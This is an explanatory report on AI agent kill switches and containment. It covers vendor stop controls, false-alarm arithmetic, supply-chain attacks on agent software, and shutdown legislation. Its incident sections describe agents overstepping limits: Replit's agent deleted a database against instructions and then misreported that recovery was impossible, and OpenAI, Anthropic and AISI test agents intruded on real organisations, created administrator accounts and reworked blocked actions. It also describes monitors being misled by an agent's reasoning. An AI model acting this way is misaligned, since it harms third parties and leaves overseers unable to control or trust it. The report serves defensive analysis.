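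By default, the detector waits an hour before repeating an alert for the same agent and problem. If staff miss the first alert about an agent that sends six bad refunds a minute, the agent could send 360 more before the second alert. Customers can shorten the wait to a minute.

### Agents that Microsoft's controls can miss

Microsoft's instructions for blocking every agent first set the new policy to "report-only", which records what the policy would have blocked but blocks nothing. Microsoft recommends this trial because a tenant-wide block can make working agents fail. The trial would waste time in an emergency, so administrators should run it beforehand and keep the policy ready to enforce.

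Even when enforced, a policy aimed at agent identities doesn't cover an agent that acts on behalf of a signed-in user. Microsoft's system then evaluates the user instead, according to EntraDiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*. If the refund agent works through an employee's login, the shop needs a different policy that stops people from signing in to agents.

Some older agents have no agent identity and appear in the system as ordinary applications. Microsoft began automatically moving agents built in Copilot Studio, its tool for making agents, to agent identities in September 2026, so the number of such agents should fall. Microsoft also warns that if agent identities are disabled, some of its products may fall back to ordinary application identities, which lack the tracking and controls designed for agents.

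The closest thing to an independent test of these controls covers people's accounts, not agents'. Insinuator describes how the Microsoft specialist Fabian Bader measured how long it took to revoke user tokens in 15 scenarios. Some tokens without Microsoft's early-revocation feature also stopped working, for example after an administrator disabled or deleted the account, so the system was stricter in places than its documentation suggested. Bader took only one series of measurements, and agents may behave differently.

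### Switches that a program can trigger

Okta, CrowdStrike and MuleSoft all leave the decision to trigger the kill switch to a person. Okta tells customers who need a response in near real time to set up alerts in their security-monitoring system and keep written instructions for staff. At MuleSoft, a detector flags suspicious activity, but someone has to review the agent's history before quarantining it.

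*Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026), from the workflow software company ServiceNow, describes an automatic switch that can disable a trigger (a rule that starts an agent) when the trigger keeps firing on the same records. By default, a day counts as a breach when at least 25 records have each set off the trigger five times. The switch can disable the trigger after three such days in a row.

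At those settings, the agent would run at least 375 times before the switch acted. If every run paid $40, the total would be $15,000. The software ships in a mode that only sends warnings, so an administrator must turn on enforcement. Re-enabling the trigger restarts the three days.

ServiceNow built this switch to prevent unnecessary charges for agent runs, and the slow response makes sense for that purpose. It would not stop a refund agent that paid a thousand different customers by mistake, because each record would set off the trigger only once. It also disables only the trigger, not runs already in progress. Advice on ServiceNow Community describes cancelling stuck runs as a separate manual task.

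Microsoft's automatic controls are broader but may also be slow. A preview feature disables agent identities after 90 days of inactivity, which would help with forgotten agents. Access policies can also take an agent's risk level into account. Microsoft lists six types of "offline" risk detection, including unusual access to resources and sudden increases in sign-ins.

In Microsoft's security products, "offline" normally means that the system calculates risk after the sign-in, not during it. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026), an outside review from July, took an earlier use of the word as a sign that the detections might not be fully enabled. Either reading is a reason not to rely on the detections for an immediate stop. Microsoft also typically re-evaluates its access policies when a token expires or after certain critical events, which adds the token delays calculated earlier.

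OpenAI uses an AI monitor that reads its agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to apparent danger, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Staff must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

Under this rule, uncertainty leads to a pause, which is good. But a refund agent could issue 180 more bad refunds in 30 minutes. The shop could instead pause the agent as soon as the alarm sounds and release it once someone confirms that the alarm was false.

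### Why automatic stops are usually mistaken

Suppose the shop's agents complete 100,000 runs in a month and ten of those runs are harmful. A detector that catches 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones would catch nine of the ten, but it would also flag about 500 of the 99,990 harmless runs. Only nine of the roughly 509 automatic stops, or 1.8%, would be correct.

Harmful runs are so rare that even a detector with a low false-alarm rate will stop far more harmless runs than harmful ones. Catching all ten harmful runs would hardly change the proportion of correct stops, since only ten of 510 would be correct. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.05% would help much more. The detector would then flag only about 50 harmless runs, and nine of about 59 stops would be correct.

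A 90% detection rate may also be too optimistic. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, each in ten trials. Half of the attacks evaded the monitor in all ten trials, and it caught only eight every time. The results come from an older model's risk report and cover attacks designed to test the monitor, so they don't give a detection rate for ordinary accidents. If the rate in the shop's example were 50%, about five of 505 stops would be correct.

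The best action for an automatic switch therefore depends mainly on the cost of stopping a harmless run. Suppose that catching a harmful run saves $600 on average, terminating a harmless one costs $20 because staff have to repair a half-finished job, and pausing a harmless one costs $2 in delay and checking.

| Automatic response | Saved on 9 harmful runs | Cost of 500 false alarms | Net result |
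|---|---|---|---|
| Terminate | $5,400 | $10,000 | $4,600 loss |
| Pause for review | $5,400 | $1,000 | $4,400 gain |

With these invented but plausible costs, the same detector is worth using to pause agents but not to terminate them. If a harmful run could destroy a customer database, termination might also be worthwhile, but a pause would still cost less as long as it prevented the same damage.

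To meet that condition, the gateway should refuse the agent's calls during the pause, and any queued refunds should wait. Staff can then terminate the few runs that prove harmful and resume the others where they left off.

Reviewing 509 alarms at five minutes each would also take about 42 hours a month. Reviewers who find that 98% of alarms are false may start dismissing them without looking, which would let the nine harmful runs through. If the shop can't spare the time, it should make the detector less sensitive or apply it only to actions that are hard to undo.

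### Who should be allowed to stop an agent

Requiring senior approval makes unnecessary stops less likely but delays necessary ones. If it takes 15 minutes to reach a director, the refund agent can send another 90 bad refunds, worth $3,600. Stopping the agent by mistake for 15 minutes would make some customers wait that long for their money. The person on call should therefore be able to stop this agent without asking anyone.

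Requiring two people to approve a stop can also delay it. If each of two employees answers an urgent call within five minutes 90% of the time, and their absences are unrelated, both will answer in time only 81% of the time. The shop could accept that for a stop that shuts down every agent in the company, since a mistaken one would be expensive. A second person is also useful for restarting an agent, because a delay then does little harm and a hasty restart could repeat the damage.

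Microsoft's sponsor role is close to this arrangement. Every agent identity must have a sponsor, a person or group accountable for its purpose. Sponsors can disable the agent but need an owner or administrator to enable it again, according to EntraDiff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026). The shop could make its on-call team the sponsor of the refund agent and leave restarts to someone else.

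Giving the on-call team an administrator's role would be riskier. Datadog Security Labs points out that Microsoft's Agent ID Administrator can also add credentials to a blueprint, which is enough to take over every agent made from it. Anyone who stole an on-call employee's account could then use the agents, not just stop them. MuleSoft's manual lists permissions to create and edit gateway configurations among those its users need, so the person who quarantines an agent may also be able to weaken the rules that contain it.

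An attacker could also misuse the kill switch, for example by disabling a shop's refund service on its busiest day. Companies can't remove this risk without slowing their response to real emergencies, but they can make misuse obvious and easy to reverse. GitHub records each revocation in an audit log and emails the affected users, who would quickly report a revocation that made no sense. MuleSoft's record is hash-chained, meaning each entry contains a hash of the one before it, so an intruder who changed an old entry would break the chain.

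The agent should have no permission to use the switch, restore its own access or edit the rules. A coding agent with an administrator's credentials might do any of these while trying to finish its task. The stop controls therefore need separate accounts, which the on-call team should be able to use even when the company's ordinary login system is down.

The last choice is how much to stop first. Microsoft's controls run roughly from narrow to broad. The narrowest, *Stop a session*, ends one session of an agent hosted on its platform. The next steps are disabling that agent, disabling its blueprint and blocking all agents. Disabling a blueprint in all tenants may also break agents that belong to other organisations.

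A narrow stop is a sensible first step when one conversation has gone wrong and the other agents look normal. The on-call employee can watch the payment records for a minute and move to a broader stop if bad refunds continue. At six bad refunds a minute, trying the narrow stop first would cost about $240. But if the evidence points to an altered SDK, every agent that uses it may have the same fault, so the employee should start by stopping all of them.

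### Rehearsing a stop and a restart

MuleSoft advises customers to decide in advance what a soft stop and a hard stop mean for each important agent. It also suggests that they practice killing and restoring an agent that isn't in production before they have to do it for real.

For the refund agent, a rehearsal could use a copy connected to a test payment account:

1. Start a batch of test refunds, including one that goes to a sub-agent and one that waits in a queue.
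2. Ask the on-call employee to stop the agent, using only the written instructions and the permissions they normally have.
3. Record when the employee gave the order and when the test account received its last refund.
4. Restore the agent and check that it doesn't repeat any refund.

The second step would show whether an employee lacks the right permission or doesn't know that Okta's procedure leaves old tokens valid. The third measures the time that suppliers leave out of their documentation. The shop should repeat the exercise at night or on a holiday, when fewer people are available, and after any change to the gateway or the agent's credentials.

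A rehearsal shouldn't be limited to one agent. Microsoft's report-only mode can show which agents a tenant-wide block would affect. It can't show how quickly they would stop, because it doesn't block anything, so the shop also needs the single-agent rehearsal.

### Should companies limit access instead?

Some critics think kill switches draw attention away from better protection. In *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, Smith (2026) writes, "The kill switch is dead. Containment isn't." Containment means limiting in advance what an agent can access and how much it can do.

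A limit is preferable mainly because it works before anyone notices a problem. In the earlier example, the refund agent sent 252 bad refunds, worth $10,080, before the shop detected the fault and stopped it. A gateway that allowed at most $1,000 of refunds a day would have let through no more than 25, without anyone having to recognise the fault, find the right administrator or revoke a token.

Containment can also prevent harm that stopping an agent can't undo. In the Slashdot article, the Gartner analyst Apeksha Kaushik calls a kill switch "an emergency brake, not a rewind button". Switching off an agent doesn't retrieve customers' card details it has already copied to another company's server, but an agent without access to those details can't copy them in the first place.

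A company can also buy a kill switch, leave an agent's permissions unchanged, and then give the agent more access because the switch makes that feel safe. It is unclear how often this happens. It would be a mistake even with a fast switch, because an agent with more access can do more damage before anyone detects a problem.

But a limit has to be high enough for the agent to do its job, and the agent can do harm without exceeding it. An agent that may issue $1,000 of refunds a day can issue $1,000 of bad ones every day until somebody stops it. After ten days, the shop has lost almost as much as it would have lost without the limit. A lower limit would reduce the loss but would also delay more legitimate refunds.

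Limits can also contain mistakes, such as an old payment key that everyone forgot or a proxy without the right policy. When the shop discovers one, it will need a way to stop the agent. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* recommends using several controls together, including a kill switch, a way to isolate the agent and reverse its changes, and caps on how often it can act and how much it can spend.

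Those caps also make the kill switch more useful. If the refund agent can spend only $1,000 a day, a 15-minute delay in stopping it can't cost $3,600, so the shop can let a person check a doubtful alarm. A company that has neither control should add the spending limit first, since it doesn't depend on a detector or on anyone responding to an alarm.

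## Incidents of tampered agent software and agents stopped late

The refund agent's losses are hypothetical, but since July 2025 companies have published accounts of real incidents, some with times given to the minute. In some incidents, an attacker altered software that agents or their developers use. In others, the software was intact, and an agent did damage until someone stopped it or its task ended.

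### Amazon Q: a change to the source code

Amazon Q Developer is a coding agent that runs inside the code editor Visual Studio Code. In July 2025, an outsider added data-wiping code to it, which shipped in version 1.84.0. TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* dates the change to 13 July and reports nearly a million installs. The added code included a prompt, so the attacker apparently wanted the agent itself to delete the data.

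The underlying mistake was a GitHub token with the wrong permissions, according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). The malicious code was therefore in the official source before Amazon built the release. A signature on that release would have been genuine, and a provenance record would have named the right repository. Rebuilding the extension from source would have produced the same malicious file. Apart from staying on an older version, users' only protection was somebody reading the change.

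Security researchers noticed the change, and AWS then replaced the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85. AWS published its bulletin on 23 July, so the altered version was available for ten days at most. The bulletin initially said that someone had "attempted" a change and that no users were affected. Amazon later explained that the code had reached users but could not run because the attacker had made a syntax error.

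### Nx: a stolen publishing token

In August 2025, attackers released malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building JavaScript projects that isn't itself agent software. During installation, these versions ran a script that searched the developer's computer for sensitive data and, according to Nx, tried to use AI agents already on the machine, such as Claude and Gemini.

The attacker had stolen the token that Nx used to publish on npm. Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* gives the times on 26 August:

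| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:32 pm | The attacker publishes the first malicious version |
| 8:30 pm | A user reports the attack on GitHub |
| 8:37 pm | The attacker publishes the last malicious version |
| 10:44 pm | npm removes the affected versions |

Somebody reported the attack after about two hours, and npm took slightly longer to act. The attacker was still publishing seven minutes after the first public report, so the stolen token must still have worked.

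Nx noticed the attack because the malicious packages lacked their usual provenance records. npm accepted the packages without these records, and developers' installers didn't check for them. An optional pnpm rule that refuses a release with weaker evidence of its origin than earlier ones might have blocked the packages, but pnpm introduced it three months later.

Nx has since adopted trusted publishing and requires a person to approve every release. A later attack on TanStack showed why that approval matters.

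### LiteLLM: accounts that disagree about the time

LiteLLM is a Python library that sends requests to models from different companies, so many agents could use it between their harness and their model, with access to the keys for both. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:39 | Version 1.82.7 appears |
| 10:52 | Version 1.82.8 appears |
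| 11:48 | The research company FutureSearch discovers the attack |
| 12:44 | Bots begin flooding the public report with messages |
| 13:03 | FutureSearch notes that the project owner's account has closed the report |
| 13:38 | PyPI quarantines the project, which blocks downloads |

Most of these times come from *When security scanners become the weapon*, an account by the security company Integrity360, which says the first malicious version was available for almost three hours. Dholakia and Jaff, in *Security Townhall Updates*, put it at about 40 minutes. They run LiteLLM, so they had access to the project's own records. But FutureSearch found the malware 69 minutes after the first upload and says it was the first to report it to PyPI, which is hard to reconcile with the 40-minute figure. The longer figure is more plausible unless PyPI acted before anyone reported the malware.

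The discovery was partly luck, because the malware accidentally kept starting copies of itself until it crashed FutureSearch's system. A more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for longer.

The attackers also interfered with the warning. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes hundreds of bots diluting the discussion and suggests that the attackers controlled the maintainer's account. A company that relied on the project's page could have seen that the report was closed and concluded that nothing was wrong. PyPI could still block the downloads because it didn't need the maintainer's account.

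Researchers at Endor Labs and JFrog found that the malicious code was not in LiteLLM's source repository, according to VPN Central's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials after attackers pushed malicious versions*. Comparing the published package with the repository would therefore have revealed the added code. Pinning dependencies to exact versions also kept the malicious releases out of LiteLLM's official Docker image, according to the copy of the company's notice in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*.

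The company suspected that the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner in its build process. Scanners that run during a build can often read its credentials, so each added check gives attackers another program to try to alter.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists checksums for releases the company has audited and announces a clean version, built by a new process, on 30 March. Neither step retrieves stolen keys or stops machines that had already installed a malicious version from running it.

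### TanStack and Red Hat: malicious packages with valid provenance

On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries. Publishing them took six minutes, according to GDS K S's *TanStack shipped a postmortem for the 42-package npm compromise*. TanStack had done much of what security specialists recommend. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* points out that it used trusted publishing, so it had no long-lived token to steal, and that every maintainer used two-factor login.

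The attacker got malicious code into the project's release workflow and used the workflow's own temporary token. Each package then carried a valid provenance record with the correct repository, workflow and branch or tag. SLSA, which maintains the provenance standard, says in *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) that valid provenance did not protect users. This admission is reliable because SLSA has an interest in defending its standard.

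In its postmortem, quoted by AppSec Santa (2026), TanStack blames the lack of any "per-publish review". Once the maintainers had approved the workflow, any code that ran inside it could publish. Nx's manual approval would have made the attacker wait for a person, but that person would still have had to recognise 84 unexpected releases as an attack.

CybelAngel calls the TanStack attack the first documented case of malicious npm packages with valid provenance. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions from trusted publishers. If that count includes all of TanStack's, this one six-minute attack accounts for about 70% of it, and the total is a poor guide to how many separate attacks have come through trusted publishers.

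Three weeks later, on 1 June, attackers did something similar to more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages. They used a maintainer's account to add a fake release workflow that published the packages from temporary branches of the source repository. BoostSecurity Labs' *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* reports that the packages passed every trust control, including the provenance check. The rules protecting the main branch made no difference because the attackers never touched it.

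A stricter provenance check that accepted releases only from Red Hat's main branch should have rejected the packages built from a temporary branch. A similar check would have accepted TanStack's packages, because their records named the right branch or tag. Few users would have had such a check, because full identity checks raise many false alarms, as Santos-Grueiro found.

The table applies two checks to each incident. The entries are inferences from how the attacks worked, except for Nx's missing provenance and the valid provenance of TanStack and Red Hat.

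| Incident | Where the attackers made the change | Provenance check | Comparison with a build from the official source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q | Source code | Misses it | Misses it |
| Nx | After the build, with a stolen token | Detects it | Detects it |
| LiteLLM | Between the source and PyPI | Detects it if earlier releases had provenance | Detects it |
| TanStack | Inside the release workflow | Misses it | Probably detects it |
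| Red Hat | A fake workflow on a temporary branch | Detects it only if the rule names the branch | Probably detects it |

A lockfile made before the attack would have kept all five out until the next update. Waiting a day before updating would also have avoided the Nx and LiteLLM attacks, but not necessarily the Amazon Q one.

Attackers can also threaten the signing process. In April 2026, OpenAI found a security issue involving the developer tool Axios. OpenAI had no evidence that anyone had altered its software, but it took steps to protect the process that certifies its Mac applications as genuine, according to *OpenAI identifies security issue involving third-party tool* (Abraham, 2026). An attacker who controlled that process could have produced a malicious application that passed the signature check.

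### Replit and OpenClaw: instructions that didn't hold

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database after its user, Jason Lemkin, had told it to make no more changes. No one had tampered with the agent. Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was using it to build an application, and the database held records on more than 1,200 executives. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said the company would separate test databases from live ones.

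A faster kill switch would not have helped, because a database can carry out a deletion in seconds and Lemkin discovered this one afterwards. No public log gives the exact time of either event. Lemkin's instruction was a cooperative stop given in advance, and the agent's permissions still allowed the deletion.

The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that the data couldn't be restored. An operator who believed such a report might give up on a recovery that would have worked, so whoever handles an incident should check the backups directly.

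In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described giving OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, access to an email inbox. The agent was supposed to suggest messages to delete and wait for approval. The inbox was so large that the software had to shorten the agent's conversation history, which removed the instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting emails. Yue had a chance to intervene, but the control she used didn't work.

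Yue quickly noticed and sent several messages from a phone telling the agent to stop, but it carried on until Yue ran to the computer and stopped the program there. Almost all the delay came between the first message and the stop. Yue didn't publish a timed log, so the delay can't be given in minutes.

An enforced stop, such as withdrawing the agent's access to the email account, might have worked from the phone. The incident also weakens the case for putting a stop rule only in the conversation, because even a model that always obeys its instructions can't follow one that the harness has removed.

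### OpenAI: ten days from the first intrusion to the stop

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to solve their test problems and had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI reports that its agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

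| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June, hour unpublished | A monitor alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal server, takes it offline and revokes their credentials |
| 7 July, hour unpublished | OpenAI resumes hacking tests |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 9 July, 02:28 | First action in Hugging Face's timeline |
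| 13 July, 14:14 | Last action in Hugging Face's timeline |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitor alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion and blocks new runs of the test |

Ten days and 15 hours passed between the first action at Hugging Face and when OpenAI began the shutdown. The last alert came only five and a half hours before the end. Faster shutdown software could have saved at most those last hours, while acting on the June alert might have prevented the intrusion.

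Ending one test in June probably wouldn't have been enough. On 5 July, OpenAI stopped the agents' access to the compromised server. It closed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing two days later, but within about a day agents had found another route to the internet. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of agents leaving each other messages. Restarting the tests therefore deserved at least as much scrutiny as stopping them.

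Hugging Face ended the intrusion on its own side. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises the company's timeline of about 17,600 actions, the last of them after its security team cut network access. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents but didn't identify the operator. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

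Cutting the agents off from Hugging Face didn't stop them at OpenAI. Almost six days later, agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems, which is what finally triggered the alert of 19 July. They remained active while staff investigated:

| Time after the alert | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 hours 40 minutes | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys |
| 3 hours 56 minutes | Agents gain full control of a machine outside their container |
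| 4 hours 45 minutes | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 5 hours 31 minutes | Agents solve the assigned test problem |
| 5 hours 34 minutes | Staff begin stopping the tests |

One agent run achieved its goal three minutes before the stop began. OpenAI doesn't say when the stop was ordered, so we can't tell how much of the delay was spent finding the cause, deciding what to do or operating the controls.

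Staff deleted the administrator account at 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after they began stopping the tests. Signing-key material left behind by earlier agents had already survived from the week before. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how a different model found this material in a separate test on 19 July and used it to create a new administrator credential. Ending only the first group's processes would have left the key there for the next group.

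Shutting down the models took longer still. By 23 July, OpenAI had reports that everything using that family of research models was off. It stopped all training and use of the main model involved on 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down one more saved version it had since found running at low traffic. Like the unregistered routes in Zhu and Wang's design, a copy missing from the inventory can keep running after the shutdown is thought to be complete.

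The number of agents also made it impractical to stop only some of them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used the same message board between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI is now building controls that can stop every test or agent of a certain type at once. It is also working on automatic termination when on-call staff don't respond.

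OpenAI says that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the intrusion. This is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because the company already knew what had happened when it made the comparison. An alert also has to lead to the right decision, and the June alert did not.

### Anthropic: intrusions found months afterwards

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic found a fourth in August. Each model was supposed to attack only a simulated target.

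| Model | What it did | What ended the activity |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not described |
| Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and reached several hundred rows of a company's data | Not described, but the model didn't stop on finding that the target was real |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package that 15 outside systems ran | PyPI removed the package after about an hour |
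| Internal research model | Broke into a company's application | The model stopped after concluding that the target was real |

Anthropic has published dates but no clock times for the individual actions. The fourth case happened in January, so about seven months passed before anyone found it. The earliest of the other three cases happened in April. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day and identified those three cases the next day. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach hadn't noticed the intrusions.

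The order on 23 July prevented new tests but came too late to stop the runs that had caused the harm. Those runs took 10 to 34 hours of active work, according to Anthropic, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to intervene. For most of the tests, the company reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Two of the cases bear on whether a model can be trusted to stop itself. The internal research model stopped when it realised it had reached a real company. But when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most of the reruns, so the original stop may have been luck. The version of Opus 4.6 apparently tried to abandon its task and couldn't. A harness should therefore give an agent a working way to quit, because an agent that tries to stop may otherwise carry on.

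The Mythos 5 case involves both kinds of incident in this section, because the attacker who published the malicious package was an agent. PyPI's automatic systems removed the package, but only after it had sent Mythos 5 a security company's credentials. The model used these to enter more of that company's systems, and removing the package could not undo that access.

Anthropic also tested whether its existing controls would have intervened in the first three cases. One control, an automatic reviewer in its coding product that refuses dangerous actions, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's. When the reviewer blocked Mythos 5, the model often tried a similar action another way. Blocking single actions may therefore let an agent keep trying, while ending the run stops it.

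A separate monitor, which reads transcripts after the fact, would probably have missed Mythos 5 altogether. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions because the model's written reasoning firmly described the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and results, the rate rose to about 50%, so an agent's reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it.

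Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a monitor, added since then, that checks for attempts to leave the test environment during a test. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The first stop no longer requires a human decision, but it still depends on the monitor detecting the attempt. In Anthropic's later tests, its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in these cases.

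### The AI Security Institute: an hour from alert to stop

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gives the clearest example of a fast stop. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 test runs in July 2026 in which AISI deliberately gave agents internet access. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

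The unwanted activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, a security monitor flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff started reviewing the agent's work within minutes. They ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The activity could have continued for up to three days before the alert.

AISI stopped its agents faster than OpenAI did, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because AISI had 122 runs of one exercise on its own machines, and a single discovery on GitHub made the problem obvious. OpenAI first noticed unusual activity by an internal account, which it then had to trace to a test. Still, AISI stopped all related tests at once, before reviewing them, so the harm did not continue while it investigated.

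Ending the runs did not remove the agents' public accounts and messages. During the tests, one agent had posted instructions on GitHub for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what remained. OpenAI's leftover signing key caused the same kind of problem, so an operator who stops an agent also needs to search for anything it left that another agent could use.

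### Knight Capital: 45 minutes with a faulty trading system

Software could do serious damage within minutes even before language models existed. On 1 August 2012, a system at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, began sending millions of unintended orders when the market opened. Staff took about 45 minutes to stop it, and the company lost more than $460 million.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in a 2013 order. Knight had installed new software on seven of its eight trading servers, but a technician had missed the eighth. That server still contained an old function that the new orders accidentally activated. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the system made more than four million trades.

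Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Nobody acted on them, partly because they weren't designed as alerts. As with OpenAI's alert in June, the warnings came before the worst damage, though OpenAI's staff did investigate theirs.

Knight's staff noticed the problem well before they worked out its cause, and they tried to diagnose it while the system was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which activated the old function there too and made the losses worse. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate written procedures for responding to such an incident.

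Blocking all of the system's orders before they reached the market would not have required a diagnosis. It would have delayed legitimate customers, but with losses of $10 million a minute, even a long interruption would probably have cost less. For the same reason, it makes sense to refuse the refund agent's payments at the gateway before deciding whether the SDK, the prompt or the model is at fault.

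An integrity check could also have prevented the incident. Comparing hashes across the eight servers before trading began would have shown that one was running different software.

### What the published accounts leave out

The SEC could demand Knight's records and published them in an order against the company, but most accounts of AI incidents come from the companies involved, which choose what to release. OpenAI asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate its agents' behaviour, but only for the period between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI is the only source for what happened outside that period, including the alert in June, the decision not to stop the test and the five and a half hours on 19 July.

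Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated at OpenAI for six days in total. They report that the company removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. Hugging Face's records also support part of the account, because its investigators had independently found the name of an OpenAI server. The evidence for the intrusion is therefore much stronger than the evidence about how OpenAI made its decisions. METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader, giving METR at least eight weeks and access to transcripts from outside the incident periods.

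Companies' first accounts can also be wrong without any intent to mislead. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures and said Claude had believed its targets were simulated. After further tests, Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. It also concluded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. Anthropic had missed the January case as well, because its first search, which covered 141,006 transcripts, left some out. Its second search covered about 481 million.

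Published incidents overrepresent agents that were stopped late. If an employee notices a misbehaving agent and stops it in ten seconds, the company has little reason to write a report. Suppose a company stops 200 agents a year, 195 of them within a minute, and publishes reports on only the five that took hours. Readers would conclude that its controls usually fail, although they worked quickly 97.5% of the time.

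Nobody can publish an incident they haven't found, which creates the opposite bias. Anthropic's earliest case went unnoticed for seven months and was found only because a competitor's disclosure prompted a search. Other companies may have similar transcripts they have never checked. The two biases could partly cancel out, but we don't know by how much.

Few accounts include the number of runs that went well, and the 13 bug reports that Khan collected also lack it. Any total applies only to its own set of tests. In its first search, Anthropic found harmful intrusions in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, while AISI found unauthorised actions in ten of 122, or about one in 12. AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet and used a different test, so these figures can't be averaged into a failure rate for the shop's refund agent.

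## Laws and government orders to shut down AI systems

In July 2026, OpenAI alone decided when to stop the agents that had broken into Hugging Face. Politicians in Washington and California have since proposed letting officials order such shutdowns, but by early December neither Congress nor California's legislature had passed any of these proposals. The European Union has required a kill switch for automated trading since 2018, but its rule requiring a stop control for high-risk AI systems doesn't apply yet.

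### California: from a veto to an executive order

The first promises were voluntary ones, made by 16 AI companies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies agreed to set limits on risk and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model that they couldn't keep within those limits. They didn't promise a way to stop a model already in use, though some newspapers called the agreement a kill switch.

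California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. The requirement would not have covered copies outside the developer's control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous.

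Newsom returned to the idea on 18 September 2026. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes an executive order in which he asks two state agencies to recommend, by 16 November, how California could require a kill switch, outside evaluations and wider reporting of incidents. The order doesn't make any company build a switch or let any official use one.

The agencies' report came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would have to write shutdown procedures and have them verified, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the state could use this power when a company refuses to contain a system that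 has gone wrong. Developers of large systems would also have to show that they can shut them down.

The report suggests that officials, rather than AI companies, could choose each company's auditor. A staff member at METR, which does such evaluations, told a state hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. That pressure matters for a shutdown test because a company could choose an easy one, such as stopping a single idle server.

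These are still recommendations. Legislators can propose bills when they return on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority".

### Representative Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act

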